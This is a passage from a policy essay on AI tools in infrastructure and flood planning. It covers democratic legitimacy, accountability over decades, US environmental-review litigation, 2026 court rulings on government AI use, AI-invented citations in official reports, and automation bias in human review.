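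HM Treasury already deals with some of this by not letting benefit-cost ratios alone decide between projects. Officials must also consider risks, effects they cannot price, and how the gains and losses are shared. A tool that returned one best plan from one score would therefore be worse than current practice. But officials must also drop any option that fails the proposal's objectives, except for carrying on as now. If the objective is "protect the town where it stands until 2100", helping people to move away never reaches the shortlist, so the wording of the objective may matter more than how the tool searches for a plan.

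### Why a correct answer may still fail

Some planners doubt that anyone can define the right objective in advance. The best-known version of this argument is *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), by the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber, both at the University of California, Berkeley. They wrote it after American governments had spent a decade trying to apply the engineering methods of the space and defence programmes to cities.

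Rittel and Webber contrasted "tame" problems with "wicked" ones. A chess problem is tame because everyone knows the rules and can recognise a solution. Most problems of public policy are wicked, by which they meant tricky, not evil. They listed ten features of such problems, several of which apply directly to planning tools:

- People cannot fully describe the problem before they have thought about solutions. Someone who proposes a wall thinks the problem is the sea, while someone who proposes moving homes thinks the problem is where the town was built.
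- Solutions are better or worse, not true or false, and people judge them by different values.
- Nothing in the problem tells planners when they have finished. They stop because they run out of time, money or patience.
- Every attempt has lasting consequences. A city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then put the neighbourhood back.

In "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber concluded that planning should be a process of argument in which participants gradually form a picture of both the problem and the solution. The core of the democratic objection to AI planners is that, if planning is partly how a town settles its conflicts, software that delivers the answer at the start skips the arguments that help settle them.

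Better software eases some of these difficulties. A simulation lets planners test thousands of designs for a wall before building it, which the planners Rittel and Webber described could not do. Parts of a wicked problem can also be tame. Once a town has agreed how much rain its drains should handle, an engineer or a program can work out the size of the pumps. But searching through designs faster doesn't help residents agree on whether the town should stay where it is.

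Ignoring residents can be a mistake even for a government that cares only about results. Suppose the program's best plan would bring £100 million of net benefits but has a 50% chance of surviving protests, court cases and the next election. A plan that residents helped to write would bring £80 million and has a 90% chance. On average, the program's plan is worth £50 million and the plan residents helped to write is worth £72 million. This calculation leaves out part of the objection, which is that many people believe they have a right to a say over their own town whether or not it improves the plan.

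Relying on consent has its own problems. Homeowners with time and lawyers can resist a plan more effectively than tenants, so the plan that meets the least resistance may be the one that harms the people least able to object. A public meeting may also leave out the people who will live behind the wall in 2100, whom a discount rate represents, if only crudely.

### The case for writing the objective down

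Supporters of planning tools can reply that officials already make these trade-offs, often without telling anyone. An engineer who protects the most valuable property first has in effect set *e* to zero, even if the engineer has never heard of income weights. With software, someone has to enter a number, which residents can then find and dispute.

The history of the British discount rate supports this. Because the Treasury had published the inputs to its rate, Freeman and Groom could show that the 2% growth figure was an average for 1949 to 1999 and out of date. They couldn't have checked a minister's private sense of how much the future matters in the same way.

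It also shows that publication alone can achieve little. The headline rate stayed at 3.5% for more than twenty years, and officials applied the income weights inconsistently even though the guidance was public. The Stockholm Resilience Centre similarly warns that a more transparent AI model does not automatically lead to more trust or better decisions.

Explicit numbers can make agreement harder. A farmer and a conservationist may both support turning a field into a flood meadow, one for the compensation and the other for the birds. They can agree to the same plan without agreeing on what a bird is worth. A tool that required them to settle that figure first could start an unnecessary argument. The figure is more useful when they can't agree on a plan, because it shows what they disagree about.

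A council could get most of the benefit by publishing the objective early, along with the aims it considered and left out. Residents could ask the council to rerun the search with their own aims, and the council could publish any plan that the change brought back. A program that already had the data could do this in minutes, whereas a resident who wants a consultant's study redone has to pay for it.

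### Do people accept decisions made with algorithms?

People seem to accept an algorithm more readily as an adviser than as a decision-maker. *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, 2020) describes an online experiment that compared how 572 people reacted to decisions made by EU politicians alone, by AI alone, and by both together.

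Participants tended to see AI as illegitimate when it decided alone. They rated joint decisions by AI and politicians as highly as decisions by politicians alone, for both the process and the results. But they thought politicians alone gave citizens the most opportunity to take part. Keeping a human in charge therefore did not remove the worry about citizens having a say, which is the part of legitimacy most central to the democratic objection.

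A 2021 survey by IE University in Spain looks more favourable to machines, with 51% of Europeans supporting giving some seats in their national parliaments to an algorithm. This support may reflect a low opinion of politicians more than trust in software. Both studies predate ChatGPT, and attitudes may have changed since.

Neither study asked people to accept a real loss. A better test would follow residents whose street had been left outside a flood wall. Researchers could truthfully tell each group of residents whether engineers, a program, or engineers using a program had chosen the wall's route. They could then compare how many residents in each group accepted the decision, and whether an explanation or a chance to appeal made a difference.

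### Can AI help people agree?

AI can also help with the argument itself. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested a language model as a mediator in small groups discussing British political questions. It worked in several steps:

1. Each member of the group wrote down an opinion.
2. The model drafted many possible statements for the whole group.
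3. Another model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the rankings to pick a winner.
4. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system used their comments to write a revised one.

Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer and less biased, though they chose the AI's statement only 56% of the time in the direct comparison. Participants' views also moved closer together, and the result held in an online citizens' assembly that matched the British population. The successful statements included minority criticisms as well as the majority's view.

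This is good evidence that AI can help a group word a shared position. A flood plan is a harder test, because someone may lose a farm to a flood wall, whereas the study's participants gave up nothing by agreeing on a statement. The human mediators were not professionals, so the study compares AI with a fairly weak baseline. The system also has an objective built into its voting rule, which determines how much a strongly opposed minority can influence the statement. A different rule could produce a different "common ground".

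Trials closer to local planning have reported less. The Stockholm Resilience Centre describes a system that let non-experts see on a map the trade-offs between urban development and protecting nature, and refine the plans together. Participants said the clear pictures made them more confident in decisions made with AI. But they could have been just as confident in a bad plan, and an ordinary map might have had the same effect. A project at Utrecht University lets people compare AI-generated strategies for Dutch flood protection that balance farming, cities and shipping, but the chapter describing it gives no results.

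The Stockholm Resilience Centre warns that using language models to simulate people can give a biased or oversimplified picture of them, especially of marginalised groups, and that researchers may be unable to tell when the error is large enough to matter. Even if simulating residents would save time, a council should therefore be most reluctant to do it for those it finds hardest to reach.

To find out whether AI mediation improves real plans, a government could choose twenty towns that need new flood defences and randomly give half of them an AI mediator and a trade-off tool. The other half would get a professional mediator and the same budget, data and time. Researchers would first compare how many towns in each group had reached agreement by the end of the last meeting. Some years later, they would also need to check how many plans had survived legal challenges and elections, how many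 defences were under construction, and whether the people who lost land still thought the process had been fair.

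## Who answers for a decision when the AI's advice was wrong?

Software that recommends a flood barrier may be wrong about the sea, the ground or the cost, even after the council has agreed what the barrier should achieve. People who then ask who is accountable may want someone to explain the decision, a way to challenge it, or someone to bear the consequences. A government can provide one of these without the others. For example, a council might publish all its reasoning when nobody affected has the money to contest the decision.

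### What forty years do to accountability

Suppose a council approves a barrier in 2028 on the advice of an AI planning tool, and the sea comes over it in 2068.

| Demand | In 2028 | In 2068 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the decision | Officers can rerun the model and question the supplier | The officers have retired, and the supplier has closed or withdrawn that version |
| Challenge it | Residents can object and go to court | The time limit for going to court passed decades ago |
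| Bear the consequences | The council can discipline staff or withhold payment | Flooded residents and the taxpayers of 2068 pay |

Legal challenges have short time limits because builders and lenders need to know that a permission will stand. In England, people usually have six weeks to ask a court to review a planning permission. In the United States, most challenges to an environmental review must begin within six years. Both limits expire long before anyone can check a sea-level forecast for 2068. A legal challenge can therefore test only how officials reached the decision, so officials have to keep evidence of their process from the start.

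The flood would not prove that the advice was wrong, either. If the tool correctly gave the barrier a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in 40 years is about 33%. Suppose fifty councils had used the same tool for similar barriers on unconnected coasts. About 17 of the barriers should fail at least once in that time. If 30 did, that would be strong evidence of a fault in the tool, provided somebody had kept all fifty forecasts. For a single barrier, the fair test is whether officials acted reasonably on what they could have known in 2028.

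The threat of punishment in 2068 won't influence an official who retires in 2035. Penalties can work only for conduct that others can see at the time, such as ignoring a warning or signing an unread report. An institution that will still exist in 2068 has to pay for the repairs.

### What American courts require of an environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires the impact statements that PermitAI's tools help to draft, and it provides the most developed legal test of such documents. It applies to more than 100,000 federal actions a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). An agency generally has two years to complete a full environmental impact statement and 150 to 300 pages to write it in. The agency may still approve a harmful project because, in the Supreme Court's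 words, the act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

Opponents can sue, and judges then ask whether the agency took a "hard look" at the effects or acted in a way that was "arbitrary and capricious". Saren (2025), in *Using AI in NEPA Review*, sets out the Supreme Court's test. An agency acts arbitrarily if it:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
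- entirely ignored an important part of the problem
- gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence
- reached a conclusion too implausible to count as a difference of expert opinion.

In court, the agency has to defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time. Its lawyers cannot supply better ones later, so it is too late to hire a consultant to explain a model's answer once someone has sued.

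Opponents of an agency's decision can get an explanation and challenge the decision in court. If the agency loses, the court will ordinarily cancel the decision, such as a permit for a pipeline. This does little about the consequences, because these cases do not make the official or the software company pay for the damage.

#### Deference and its limits

In May 2025 the Supreme Court made such challenges harder to win. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a planned railway to carry oil from Utah, the court held that judges owe agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and content of an impact statement. Lower courts cancelled an agency action in only three cases between that decision and March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026).

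Agencies can still lose in court when their analysis is inadequate. In February 2026, a judge threw out the impact statement behind thousands of Wyoming oil wells because the agency had not adequately considered drilling them in phases (Bloomberg Law's *Wyoming Oil Drilling Project Approvals Rejected by Federal Judge* (2026)). Two months earlier, a court in Montana cancelled approvals for a forestry project near Yellowstone because the agency's record lacked the specific analyses the law requires (the National Law Review's *Montana Decision Reaffirms That Federal Environmental Laws Require Specific, Record Based Analyses* (2026)). Either omission could easily go unnoticed in a well-written AI draft.

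Saren points out that in an earlier ruling, *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court by contrast told judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of accepting an agency's reading. A judge might therefore treat the use of AI as a question of law, such as whether the act allows software to do this part of the work, and decide it independently. Or the judge might treat it as a technical question, such as which data to use, and defer to the agency. Whether an AI-assisted statement is upheld could depend on which approach the judge takes.

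This uncertainty could delay projects by more time than AI saves. Agencies win about 80% of cases about full impact statements, but the median time from approval to a final court decision is nearly two years, according to the Institute for Progress' *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop*. Suppose AI drafting saves two months and a lawsuit delays the project by 24. Using AI would then lose time on average if it raised the chance of a lawsuit by more than about 8 percentage points.

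### The Interior Department's human in the loop

The US Interior Department manages large areas of public land, and its decisions on drilling, mining and power lines often need environmental reviews. Its secretary, Doug Burgum, issued an order on AI on 30 September 2025 (Richards, *Burgum launches AI initiative at Interior Department*, 2025). According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, the order covers permits and energy projects and requires a "human-in-the-loop", meaning a person who supervises the system. In its own plan, the department promises "meaningful human oversight" and the ability to intervene (McMaster, *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan*, 2025).

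Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm that advises businesses on permits, says it is not yet clear whether courts will defer to agencies that rely on AI. It recommends explaining the human part of the decision in the record. A note of what the official checked, changed and rejected might do that, but a signature would not.

Meanwhile, the department has given outsiders fewer chances to find mistakes. Environmental groups have sued over a rule that exempts draft impact statements from public comment, according to Georgetown Law's *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum's DOI*. The department's final rule requires public comment when an agency begins an impact statement, but Chris Winter of the University of Colorado told E&E News, in *Interior claws back NEPA regs*, that the rule would limit comment on reviews. People who comment at the start can suggest what to study, but they can't find errors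 in a draft before it is written. If they never see the draft, the official in the loop may be the last person able to catch an error before approval.

#### Saren's proposals

Saren identifies five ways AI could cause an agency to lose in court. Officials might be unable to explain a model's answer, or might accept it without checking. The model might have learned from old or unsuitable data. It might summarise public comments without answering them, or favour the kinds of project that agencies chose in the past.

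Her main example is an imaginary wind farm off the Atlantic coast. An agency uses a model to estimate how many migrating birds the turbines will hit, but the model was trained mostly on data about Pacific coast birds, so it underestimates the danger to Atlantic species such as the red knot.

Saren wants Congress to require explanations, complete logs, sound data, answers to public comments, and a human official who takes responsibility for the conclusions. For the explanations, she suggests SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it. In her invented example, the autumn migration adds 0.35 to the predicted risk of bird collisions, night lighting adds 0.22, and dimmer flashing lights subtract 0.15. Together they put the estimate 0.42 above the model's average prediction. These numbers would help an official see which inputs drove the prediction, but not whether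 it was correct, because they would still add up if the model had been trained on data from the wrong coast.

Her proposal that courts test reliability goes further. Judges would decide legal questions for themselves and assess the technical work under the *Daubert* test, which American judges use to determine whether expert evidence is reliable enough to hear. They consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards govern its use, and whether specialists accept it. For the wind farm, the agency would have to show how well the model predicted collisions at Atlantic sites that were not in its training data. That would reveal the problem with the birds, which the SHAP figures would not show.

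The test would not fit easily into environmental cases. Judges usually decide them from the agency's written record, without a trial at which experts testify, and under *Seven County* they are supposed to defer to the agency on technical matters. Nobody can know the model's error rate in 2068, but a judge could still require the agency to say so and to explain why the project makes sense without knowing it.

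### Two American rulings from 2026

Two federal judges dealt with apparent or admitted uses of AI in government decisions in 2026, although neither case involved an environmental review.

On 7 May, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled against the government for cancelling more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million (Bloomberg Law, *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million*, 2026). An employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body, had given ChatGPT each grant's description and asked whether it related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He asked for an answer in fewer than 120 characters. On this basis, the government classified an anthology of Jewish writers' stories about the Holocaust as DEI.

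In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the government argued that any bias against particular viewpoints came from ChatGPT. McMahon (2026) replied, "There is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT." Officials had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name one case in which the employee had read ChatGPT's reason, disagreed and kept the grant.

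McMahon found that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She did not bar agencies from using AI. Other judges don't have to follow her ruling, but her reasoning would make it hard for a planning agency to blame its software.

The other ruling came on 19 August, when the US District Court for the District of Columbia temporarily blocked new conditions on grants for preventing teenage pregnancy in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). Judge Christopher Cooper called the policy "likely arbitrary and capricious", mainly because the department had imposed conditions that Congress did not intend or had not explained them. He also noted that the department's notices cited studies that seemed not to exist or not to support its claims, which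 he called "a hallmark of AI generated citations" in a passage quoted by Public Citizen, a campaign group. According to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), two of seven cited articles appeared to be invented and three were not in the journals named. The judge inferred the use of AI from the pattern of errors, but the evidence would have been just as poor if a person had invented it.

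More cases may follow. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, reports a warning from former federal officials that courts could overturn rules that agencies make with the help of AI. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each public comment supports or opposes a proposed rule. This counts opinions quickly, but agencies must also address the substance of the comments. Saren imagines a fishing association that submits its own records of falling catches, which the final statement omits without explanation. She suggests a table linking each concern to the part of the analysis that answers it, which residents could use to find out what happened to their evidence.

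### Responsibility in England and the European Union

MHCLG says the planning officer "remains the key decision maker" in England's trial of PlanAssist, but in law the decision belongs to the council. If the council refuses permission, the applicant can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate. If it grants permission, a neighbour who thinks the tool missed a protected tree cannot appeal and has to ask a court to rule the permission unlawful.

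In its account, MHCLG does not say who would pay if the tool made a mistake. It might be the council, the ministry that commissioned the tool or the companies that built it. The council would probably have to defend the decision first, then try to recover money from the supplier under whatever contract exists.

MHCLG promises that a human officer will always be involved, but its long-term goal is "near instant processing for routine decisions". An officer cannot read the drawings, check the map and consider a neighbour's letter in an instant, so the promise and the goal are compatible only for applications that need almost no judgement. For the rest, officers could end up simply clicking to accept the AI's recommendation. The ministry could guard against this by publishing how long officers spend on each recommendation and how often they change it.

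The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These duties include record-keeping, technical documentation and human oversight that takes account of automation bias. The EU has postponed them until December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The list covers areas such as hiring, policing, border control and access to public benefits, but not land-use planning or the choice of infrastructure projects.

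The list does include safety components used to manage and operate critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supplies. A program that protects a power network from failure could therefore count as high-risk, but one that recommends where to build the network probably would not. Yet a badly placed power line may stand for fifty years, whereas an operator can correct a bad setting within hours. Governments that want the Act's protections for planning tools will mostly have to write them into their own contracts and planning rules.

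### Invented sources in official documents

In April 2026 South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy 17 days after publishing it. At least six of its 67 sources did not exist, according to a letter from a civil rights group. The communications minister said the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them, and promised "consequence management" for those responsible. Rest of World, a news organisation, says this is the first time a government has withdrawn a document over AI-invented material.

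In Australia, academics found false references and made-up quotations in a report that the consultancy Deloitte had written for the employment department. Deloitte confirmed that generative AI had caused errors in the citations, corrected the report and refunded part of its A$440,000 fee. Another Deloitte report, on healthcare in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, also contained false citations. The province now requires bidders to disclose every intended use of AI.

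The Australian government made its supplier bear only a small consequence. If a report for the same fee led a government to build a A$500 million barrier in the wrong place, a full refund would cover less than 0.1% of the barrier's cost.

Simple checks could have caught many of these errors. Researchers found that 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong in a report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Someone who checked 20 of the 492 footnotes at random would have had a 67% chance of finding at least one error, and checking 50 would have given them a 94% chance. An official can do this in a day or two. Finding that a flood model has the wrong ground level takes much longer, and finding that its sea-level forecast is wrong may take decades.

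### Does human review catch the errors?

Most of these arrangements rely on a person to review the machine's work. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested how people treat such advice through three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' jobs. Some saw an algorithm's prediction and others saw an equivalent one from a human expert. Both groups also had other evidence that cast doubt on the prediction.

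Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any experiment. In the second, with 904 people, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a social group, whether the advice came from a person or a machine. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch benefits system had recently made them more careful.

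This is reassuring, but the warning signs were easy to see and nobody had a backlog of other cases. A reviewer who has to find the error without help may do much worse. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 45%. Planning officers do a different job, but they also have to notice what is missing from a confidently worded recommendation.

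Whether review is good enough depends on how well the institution would do without the tool. Suppose officers working alone make a serious mistake in 30 of every 1,000 reports, while the tool makes one in 60 of every 1,000.

| Share of the tool's mistakes that officers catch | Mistakes left in 1,000 reports |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12 |
| 50% | 30 |
| 45% | 33 |
| 20% | 48 |

The same tool could cut mistakes by more than half or increase them by 60%, depending on how often officers catch its errors. A council therefore needs to know this catch rate. It can measure it by planting errors, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans to see whether staff notice. A council could remove a flood restriction from one draft in a hundred, record whether the officer notices the omission, and correct the draft before anyone relies on it.

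Changing the order of the work may also help. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people making decisions about healthier meals. Some had to think before they could see the AI's suggestion, for example by making their own choice first. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who received the suggestion with an explanation, but they liked the systems that made them think first less. A planning officer could write down the main constraints on a site before opening the draft. This would use up some of the time saved, so a council under pressure to speed up decisions would be tempted to drop it.

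### Are today's decisions any easier to explain?

Supporters of planning tools can reply that governments already make decisions nobody can properly explain. A minister may choose a railway route after private conversations, then ask officials to write down respectable reasons. Consultants' spreadsheets can be as hard to inspect as any model. HS2 Ltd could not accurately say how much of its railway it had built. One clear advantage of software is that residents can ask a council to rerun a model with a changed assumption, such as a higher sea level, which they can't do with a minister's conversation.

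Software can also make errors easier to trace. If a planning tool misreads one policy in 1% of 300,000 applications, it makes 3,000 mistakes, probably far more than any single officer could make. But with good logs, the council or ministry can list every affected application within hours of finding the fault, which it could not do for an officer who had misunderstood the same policy for years.

The reply doesn't justify a tool that keeps no logs, or a supplier that refuses to let anyone inspect its model. Objectors at a public inquiry can question an engineer about a spreadsheet, and the engineer can be expected to know how it works. If the engineer can say only that the model recommended the site, the public has lost the chance to question someone who understands the analysis. Comparing the processes fairly therefore means looking at how much each one lets people find out, including how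 easily they can discover that nobody knows the answer.

### Safeguards that could last for decades

Governments could add several safeguards to human review, and most would improve decisions made without AI as well.

| Safeguard | What it lets people do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published models and assumptions | Rerun the plan with different figures | Few people have the time or skill |
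| Logged versions | Reconstruct the advice years later | The supplier withdraws the model |
| Independent challenge | Find errors before approval | Both teams use the same faulty data |
| Funded experts for objectors | Dispute the technical evidence | Opponents use the money only to delay |
| Scheduled review | Correct the plan while it still matters | A later government cancels the review |

For each run of a model, Saren suggests saving the input data, settings, details of the computer system and a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the exact model file. The hash can prove which model the agency used, but nobody can rebuild the model from it. A council that rents a language model over the internet may have no copy of it by 2068. The council could require the supplier to deposit a copy with a national archive, although companies will be reluctant to hand over their most valuable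 models, and future computers might not run them.

A cheaper solution is to keep the final case for a decision simple. A council could use a language model to find documents and compare options, then have an engineer set out the case in ordinary equations with a few pages of assumptions. Someone in 2068 could read those pages without the original software and see that the council had expected the sea to rise by 40 centimetres, when it rose by 70.

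Publication helps most when somebody has a reason to look closely. Before the council approves the plan, an independent team could look for ways it could fail, preferably using a different model and its own measurements. The council should not choose the team alone, since it might pick one that rarely finds fault. Residents may also have different concerns from official reviewers, which is a reason to pay for their experts. Canada's federal government already funds members of the public to take part in some impact assessments. A £200,000 grant would be 0.04% of the cost of a £500 million barrier. An independent panel could award it for specific technical questions to discourage delay.

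None of these steps helps if conditions change after approval, so scheduled review matters most for long-term decisions. The Environment Agency already reviews its Thames plan every ten years. For an AI-assisted plan, reviewers would compare the tool's early forecasts with measurements, check whether its supplier had reported any faults, and run the plan through a current model. A permanent office should be responsible for these reviews, as the Dutch delta commissioner is, because the people who made the decision will leave.

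That office would also need money to act on what it finds. A council that set aside £1 million a year from 2028, and earned 2% a year above inflation, would have about £60 million in today's money by 2068. It could use the fund to raise the barrier early or compensate people the plan had failed to protect. The council would have to put the money in a trust to stop later councils from spending it on something else.
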